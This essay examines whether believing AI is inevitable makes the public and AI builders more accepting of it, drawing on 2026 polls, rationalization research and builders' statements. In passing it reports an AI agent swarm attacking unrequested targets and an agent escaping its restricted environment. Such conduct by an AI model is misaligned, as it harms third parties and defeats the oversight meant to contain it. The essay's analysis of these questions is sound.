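Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults in March, 51 percent thought AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8 percent thought it was developing more slowly.

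Their opinion of AI has not improved over the same period. The table compares changes in use and expectations with changes in opinion. It also draws on Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed mostly the same people twice, four months apart.

| Share of American adults who | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
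|---|---|---|---|
| use AI chatbots | Pew Research Center | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| have used AI to research a topic | Quinnipiac University | 37% (April 2025) | 51% (March 2026) |
| expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the next 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
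| think AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| feel more concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 51% (August 2024) | 52% (June 2026) |
| expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

The last four rows give mixed evidence on whether opinion of AI is getting worse or holding steady. In the Quinnipiac poll, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good rose by 11 points. Part of that rise came from people making up their minds, since the share who thought it would do more good fell by only 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7.

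Gallup's figure for harm was already 40 percent in 2023. It fell to 31 percent as AI spread, then rose again. The fall is what one would expect if people were growing used to AI, so the polls from 2023 to 2025 alone might have seemed good evidence for rationalization. In Pew's surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent in August 2023, and has hardly changed since.

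Pew asks people whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and only 9 percent now say they are more excited. Verasight asked about each feeling separately in *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), and 61 percent agreed that they were anxious and 48 percent that they were excited, so some people must be both. If expecting AI made people more excited but no less anxious, a question like Pew's could easily miss the change.

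### Do people think AI can be stopped?

RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes the public as seeing AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", citing an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent of adults expected to use AI tools more in future. The same share agreed that products using AI made them nervous, so at least 26 percent of adults were nervous about AI and still expected to use it more. But expecting to use AI more does not necessarily mean thinking its expansion is inevitable, because a person may expect to use it more simply because she intends to.

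No pollster appears to have asked Americans directly whether anyone could stop AI or slow it down. Pollsters have often asked whether people want that, but a person can want it without believing it is possible. Most Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an Ipsos poll in which 66 percent agreed that AI development needs to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an October poll for the Associated Press, 64 percent considered AI's development too fast and 8 percent too slow.

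Questions about regulation come closer to measuring whether people think AI can be controlled. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which only 36 percent were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, slightly fewer than in 2023. Pew found that 67 percent had little or no confidence that it would do so effectively. People without confidence may think the task is impossible, or they may think the government could manage it but won't try. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, seems to be in the second group. She complained that the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted, which implies that it could stop them.

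### Why expecting AI has not made people like it

One possible reason is that people still doubt that AI's course is settled. About eight in ten adults in the Associated Press poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and few people would ask the government to do something they thought was hopeless. Some people reject the idea that AI is inevitable, and *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) classifies the ways individuals and groups have defied that idea. Drivers in the traffic experiments also resisted a law while officials could still vote it down.

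Opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, might seem to support this explanation, since residents can sometimes keep one out of their town. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly. Opposition rose by about as much among people who took both surveys, so the increase did not come from a different mix of respondents.

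But residents could object to a data center in both February and July, so the chance of stopping one doesn't explain why opposition grew. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason and 64 percent gave water use. A neighboring town's electricity bills are reason enough for people who have just read about them to oppose a data center in their own town. Doubt alone also doesn't explain why people haven't warmed to AI, because the students in the tuition study became less opposed to the increase without any reason to think it was certain.

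People may also resent having no say. The news article *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports a survey in which 57 percent felt they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, and 61 percent wanted more control. Avoiding AI altogether is hard. Pew found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, a larger share than use chatbots. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80 percent said they would refuse a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

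This explanation depends partly on the one about doubt. If people rationalize absolute restrictions, as Laurin and colleagues argue, resentment should last only while people see some way to escape AI or regain their choice. About half of American adults still don't use chatbots, so for many of them the loss of choice is far from complete. A pollster could test this by taking people who use AI equally often and comparing the opinions of those who feel they have lost control with the opinions of those who don't.

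Another explanation is that people have seen what AI does and dislike it, in which case their opinions have worsened for good reason. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) found that 58 percent of the 1,741 voters surveyed considered their lives noticeably different because of AI, though some may have meant different for the better. In the second Annenberg survey, the heaviest users were the least pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, with 29 percent expecting a positive effect and 29 percent a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9 percent expected a positive effect and 54 percent a negative one. Presumably many of these nonusers avoid AI because they dislike it, so the difference doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it. Even so, bad experiences as users seem unlikely to explain most of the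 disapproval.

AI can also harm people who never use a chatbot, through their employer or their electricity bill. Even so, much of what people fear seems to be in the future or to affect others. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

Young adults are a partial exception. They use AI more than people over 65 do and are more negative about it. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. The share who expect it to reduce jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in the last year. AI may already be making it harder for some graduates to find a first job.

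Finally, the rationalization effect may not occur outside the laboratory, or may be too weak to notice. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, also found that people had become less accepting of AI as it spread. Such trends are a poor test of the effect, though, because Americans have been hearing both that AI is spreading and that it may take their jobs. If bad news lowered approval by ten points and rationalization raised it by three, pollsters would see a fall of seven points.

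The polls rule out a strong effect, in which expecting AI leads most people to approve of it, but they are consistent with a weaker one like that in the tuition study, where students still disliked the likely increase. Bad news about jobs and electricity seems the most plausible of the other explanations for the recent changes, because it accounts for both when opinion worsened and on which subjects. Doubt and resentment might explain why people have not come to accept AI, but nobody has measured whether either has grown.

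### No experiment on AI's inevitability

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing how inevitable AI seems while keeping the news about it the same. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead varied the rules that people could choose between, and found that people who expected AI to harm them personally more strongly preferred rules that put safety first. All participants were asked to choose how to govern AI, and none were told that it could not be governed.

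The closest set-up is a short experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that model. They then rated how much they would support the project. Support was about one point higher on a five-point scale when the project had safeguards than when it had none.

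A similar story could test the effect of perceived inevitability. Some participants would read that such models will spread whatever the company does, and others would read that governments could still prevent this. Both versions would describe the same safeguards. Participants would then say how welcome the project is and, separately, how much harm it is likely to do. Including both AI researchers and members of the public could also show whether the two groups respond differently.

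## Does belief in inevitability dull concern among AI builders?

No experiment has changed how inevitable AI seems to the people who build it, so anyone who argues that this belief dulls their concern has to combine findings from elsewhere. The argument has five premises:

1. Many of the people who build advanced AI think it will come whatever they do.
2. This belief makes advanced AI look more desirable to them.
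3. What looks more desirable also looks less dangerous.
4. Both effects occur even in people who help to cause the outcome, and even when the possible harm is a catastrophe.
5. Builders who think AI less dangerous take less care.

The effect gets weaker at each step in a chain like this. Suppose that becoming convinced that AI is inevitable makes people like it more by half a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of liking lowers their estimate of the danger by 0.3 standard deviations. The estimate then falls by only 0.15 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Nobody would notice a change that small in conversation with an engineer. It could still matter if a company was close to delaying a release and the slightly lower estimate led it to go ahead.

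### What builders think is coming anyway

Half the researchers in the London survey thought AGI inevitable, but few of them worked on the most advanced systems. Some people who do have published their views, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought AI had probably been inevitable since the transistor was invented. He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

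An engineer may be sure that someone else would do her work if she resigned and still think that companies and governments could agree to hold AI back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

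In the tuition study, students disliked the same thing they could not prevent. A builder who agrees with Amodei believes that she cannot prevent AI's arrival but can prevent a disaster. The experiments on changeable systems suggest that she will want to hear bad news about AI, because she can use it. The first premise is therefore true of some leading builders if it concerns AI arriving, but not if it concerns AI going wrong. The rest of the argument works only if coming to terms with AI's arrival also makes a disaster seem less likely.

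### Approval, excuse or a reason to work on safety

On November 2, 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer spoke to the scientists of Los Alamos, the laboratory he had directed while it built the atomic bomb. He told them that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", in a speech the laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (Oppenheimer, 2023). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History published excerpts as *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, and its introduction interprets him as justifying the bomb as inevitable.

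Oppenheimer said that scientists cannot stop something like the atomic bomb because they believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the power to control it. He attributed the bomb's inevitability to what scientists value, not to the prospect of somebody else building it if they had refused, and he used that inevitability to approve of the work.

Oppenheimer also went through the reasons people had given for joining. They had worried that the enemy would get the bomb first, though this worry faded a little once it was clear the war would be won. Some had been curious, and some had wanted adventure. Others had thought the bomb was less likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed it, which resembles Anthropic's case for itself. He believed he had said all of these things at one time or another, and he warned that what people say about their motives may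 not be adequate.

Oppenheimer's approval did not lead him to play down the danger. He said many people were trying to "wiggle out" of the problem, some by dwelling on the benefits atomic energy would bring and others by calling the bomb just another weapon and not so bad. He had high hopes for atomic energy too, but he thought these attempts to play down the crisis made it more dangerous, and he proposed that nations agree to make no bombs. His speech is evidence that people reasoned much as the second and third premises predict, though he did not say how many of them had worked on the bomb. It also shows that a builder could talk of necessity and remain alarmed, although the destruction of two cities had by then made the danger hard to deny.

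Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He had just left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton knew he was using inevitability as an excuse, and it seems to have eased his sense of responsibility without making AI look better or safer to him.

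Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), comes closest to the sweet lemon pattern. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He reasoned that nobody is in charge of the whole world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He added that people could be proud of such machines as their offspring or be horrified by them, and that this felt to him like a choice.

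Sutton treats the inevitability of succession as one reason to welcome it. But he chooses this attitude openly, which is closer to what Elster called character planning than to sour grapes or sweet lemons, in which people don't see what is shaping their judgment. Sutton also thinks understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, and he had spent decades working towards it, so he might have welcomed succession even if he had thought it avoidable.

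Anthropic uses inevitability to justify both building AI and working on safety. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train Claude and to describe how it wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They call building it a "calculated bet" and argue that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders. Still, they write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They also accept full responsibility for what Anthropic does, whatever its circumstances.

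These four cases are well known because prominent people made quotable statements. They show that builders can use the same belief in different ways, but not how common each use is among the thousands of engineers whom nobody has interviewed.

### Do builders like AI because they expect it?

Most people who work on AI think well of it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in a survey the year before. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public.

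Expecting AI is unlikely to explain most of this gap, since Americans have come to use and expect more AI without liking it any better. Some builders seem to have liked the idea of AI before they expected it. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People's memories of why they chose a career are not very reliable, but the reason he gives for wanting AI has nothing to do with whether anyone could stop it.

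Company leaders often present AI as both good and hard to stop. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI justified building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, despite the risks. They expected it to lead to a much better world and thought preventing it would be difficult and risky (The Decoder, *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). Amodei likewise wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable".

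Such pairs of beliefs do not show whether one produced the other, though imagining how the person would react if the outcome were cancelled helps a little. A student who had merely talked herself into liking a tuition increase would be relieved if the trustees dropped it. Amodei would presumably be sorry if AI stopped improving, because he thinks it could cure most major diseases within ten years. If he means it, he has a reason to like AI that does not depend on its being inevitable. An engineer without strong hopes for AI might rely more on the belief that it is coming anyway, but there is no direct evidence about her. The best evidence for the second premise is still the London survey's link between thinking AGI inevitable and wanting faster development, but general optimism about the technology would explain that link equally well.

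### High hopes and high fears

If liking AI makes it look safer, few people should expect both great benefits and great risks from it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard that grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both as high. That was about twice the share of the public who did (21.2 percent) and twice the share of scientists who were simply positive about AI (20.6 percent).

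The survey does not refute the third premise, because those who saw both might have feared AI even more if they had hoped for less from it. But it does show that enthusiasm and worry often go together in this profession. O'Donovan and colleagues' own results also suggest this. Researchers were far more hopeful than the British public, but the two groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

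A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a pattern closer to the premise. Those who wanted AGI sooner tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and were more likely to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Positive feelings about AI could produce all of these answers, but so could ordinary reasoning, since someone who has concluded on technical grounds that the off switch will work has less reason to want a delay.

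Field also asked people in different professions to rate on a 5-point scale whether catastrophic risks are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The groups were tiny, and apparently only 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers answered, since the industry averages are all multiples of one fourteenth and the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh. The difference between industry and academia is smaller than its standard error. Safety researchers clearly differed from the others, but most of them came from a fellowship on AI safety, which would have attracted people who were already worried.

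### Judging what one is helping to build

Unlike the Stanford students, who had not raised their own fees, an AI builder has helped create the thing she is judging. This could make her either more or less inclined to rationalize it.

She has a great deal at stake, and the voters and students changed their judgments mainly when the outcome mattered to them. Believing that AI is dangerous may also conflict with her view of herself as a decent person, just as workers' dangerous jobs conflict with their view of themselves as sensible in Akerlof and Dickens's model. But in the large replication of the essay experiments, feeling free to refuse made no difference to people's opinions, so the fact that she chose her job may matter less than dissonance theory suggests. She can also still change what she builds, or leave, whereas Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder mainly of things they could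 not exchange.

Laurin and colleagues suspected that nobody would rationalize a sufficiently abhorrent outcome, and human extinction surely qualifies. But a builder doesn't have to persuade herself that extinction would be bearable if she thinks it unlikely. Expert estimates vary widely. Field notes that, among prominent researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Unlike a logger, who has to ignore accident records to think his job is safe, an AI engineer can find an expert who agrees with almost any estimate she likes.

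Some builders have clearly not settled on a comfortable estimate of the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He is about as responsible for advanced AI as anyone. His case shows that helping to build AI doesn't always dull concern, though it may still often do so.

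### Does less worry mean less care?

Recent events fit the fifth premise fairly well, though in reverse, with more worry leading to more care. Amodei says he changed his mind about the pace of AI because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He then called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its restricted environment.

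Among ordinary staff, the connection may be weaker. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but they also disagreed most firmly that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 on the 5-point scale, against 2.14 among safety researchers). The survey included so few people that this order could be due to chance. An engineer may think a disaster very unlikely and still carry out every test her company requires, like the worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model who thinks her job is safe but has to wear safety equipment. Her opinion matters more where no rule applies, such as when she decides whether to spend another day investigating an odd result.

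People can also become less careful without becoming less worried. The traders who canceled vaccine donations still disapproved of doing so, but they thought someone else would make the trade. If builders reason the same way, the first premise could lead directly to less caution, without the second or third.

### Why a worried person might join

A builder can accept everything the critics say about the danger and still have a good reason to work on AI. If AI will be built whether or not she helps, staying away does not prevent a disaster, but joining may make one less likely. On this view, believing that AI is inevitable leads concerned people to work on it.

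The argument depends on how likely AI is to arrive without a particular builder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of safety-minded researchers is deciding whether to start an AI company. Without them, advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it arrives. Their methods would reduce that to 18 percent, but their work would also make AI somewhat more likely to arrive at all. The overall risk is the chance that AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a disaster if it does.

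| Chance that AI arrives without them | Chance if they join | Overall risk without them | Overall risk if they join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

If arrival is almost certain, joining reduces the risk. Even if the group's work made arrival completely certain, the risk would be 18 percent instead of 19. If the chance of arrival is only 50 percent, joining increases the risk once it raises that chance above about 56 percent. The group can be equally worried about AI in both cases, but the better choice depends on how likely arrival is. Sincerely worried people could therefore increase the danger by overestimating that likelihood.

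Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, faced such a choice as an individual. In November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had left the foundation where he had worked since 2019 and would help design Claude's character. He said he was uncertain but argued that working inside a leading company might be his most effective way to make AI safer. He considered the existential risks substantial and supported restraint in making AI more capable, so if he was rationalizing his decision, he was not doing it by telling himself that AI is safe.

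### What critics reply

Some critics deny the forecast. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. This argument works well against the view that the whole course of AI is fixed, but less well against Amodei, who agrees that rules can change how companies build AI and doubts that they could stop everyone from building it.

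Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, addressed that doubt in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it without much thought. She pointed out that people have held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. Her examples show that a technology can be possible and useful and still not spread for decades. But human cloning never had many customers, whereas Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, and countries slowed it without stopping it. That is enough for Grace's argument, because she asked people to consider a slowdown and did not promise that a permanent ban would work.

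Even if AI is certain to arrive, the date matters. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also concedes that a leading company accelerates the field. These statements imply that a safety-minded company could do harm by bringing AI forward, and the table above leaves out this harm. Amodei's partial answer is that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If so, early progress may have reduced safety less than progress does now, but it would still have brought the dangerous period closer and left governments less time to prepare.

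Critics can also accept the forecast and object to how people use it. The claim that AI is "coming regardless" can justify a particular job that makes AI safer, but not every job at the same company. An engineer whose work only makes the models more capable can't use the same justification unless her work somehow supports safety work. She could cite Anthropic's constitution, which describes commercial success as central to the company's mission. This is where a sound argument could most easily become an excuse, because almost any profitable work could then count as work for safety.

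### Optimists, shareholders and convenient beliefs

If a survey found that builders who think AI is inevitable worry less than other people with the same information, rationalization would be only one possible reason.

Optimists may choose the work and pessimists may leave it, as can happen in any dangerous job. The remaining staff would then be calmer than average even though none of them had changed their minds. Field's results suggest a related explanation, since the least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. For example, 63 percent of the experts had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (Field's summary says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that cannot be right if the other 37 percent knew at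 least a little about it.) Some experts may be calm because they have not encountered the arguments, though calm people also have less reason to look for them.

Knowing a technology well can have the opposite effect. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away, because they see how it goes wrong. They think their survey supports this idea, but most of their respondents worked in universities, and those in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much. Either company staff are not the people MacKenzie meant by "closest", or something else about working at a company outweighs the problems they see.

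Pay is an obvious possible cause of dulled concern. Many AI companies give their staff shares, so an employee who concludes that her company should stop may lose a lot of money if it does. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose their value, but he recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, when his job might require him to judge that further training was unsafe.

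Carlsmith can afford to lose the money, but he would still be richer if the answer were that training could continue. Declaring this motive doesn't remove it, but it does make the bias easier for others to look for, and someone hiding the motive from himself would be unlikely to declare it. Karpf makes a similar point about Anthropic as a whole, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower development. Status may bias staff as money does, because they may want to think that their work is admirable.

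People may also adopt a belief in inevitability afterward, to excuse something they wanted to do anyway. Amodei's essays offer an unusual chance to check this, because his view changed within a year. In January 2026 he thought it was untenable to slow AI substantially, mainly because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. By September he thought companies must slow down. The reasons he gave, AI's acceleration and the incident with the agents, make a slowdown more desirable but not obviously easier to achieve, and he still described how hard it would be to check whether authoritarian governments complied. He seems to have judged a slowdown more feasible once he thought it more desirable.

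The change could have innocent explanations. An incident that frightens everybody can make agreement easier, and Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay. The change was also smaller than it sounds. In January, Amodei had already seen a path to "a slight moderation", and in September he expected progress to keep seeming fast. Still, people who say something can't be stopped should ask themselves whether they would look harder for a way to stop it if they wanted to.

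All of these explanations can be true of the same person. An optimist may join an AI company, receive shares, hear every day that AI is coming and find the thought convenient. A single survey would record that she was calm, but not which of these explanations accounted for it.

### The November proposal

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

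Altman and Brockman had both written in 2023 that superintelligence would be hard to stop, and the proposal does not quite retract this. A person can prefer never to build something and still expect others to build it, and people who propose limits that loosen over time assume that AI will keep improving. But it would be odd to propose limits on something that nobody could influence, and Altman and Brockman seem to think that companies can decide together how fast and how far AI advances. They also argue that careful companies would fall behind without shared rules, so they evidently doubt that one company can decide this alone. That is a much weaker belief than thinking that nobody can change the outcome.

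OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, while predicting that models close to today's best will become widely available. Altman and Pachocki have asked for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In October 2025, the company aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The two men now expect that by then AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. It is unclear whether they changed the target for technical or social reasons, but a company that can revise its target has some influence over what happens.

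Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using this one as a limit. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text, so it does not reflect the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models more capable. Kaplan objects to the measure but does not suggest that limits are hopeless. He writes that people must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, which implies that he thinks they can avoid it.

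If these builders carry on only because others would do it anyway, they should welcome a rule that binds everyone, and they have asked for one. So far, asking has required little of them, because the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if they didn't. OpenAI has made some sacrifices, however. It describes its September pause as a real competitive sacrifice, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that publishing its scores was another, since they show competitors where the company stands.

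During 2026, some leading builders became more worried about AI and more hopeful that companies could slow it. This shift could mean that a belief in inevitability had been suppressing their concern, or that frightening incidents raised their concern and led them to look for a way to slow AI. The incidents did happen, and these builders cite them. Amodei, for one, was already warning in January that AI could bring "slavery and destruction", even though he then thought nobody could substantially slow it.
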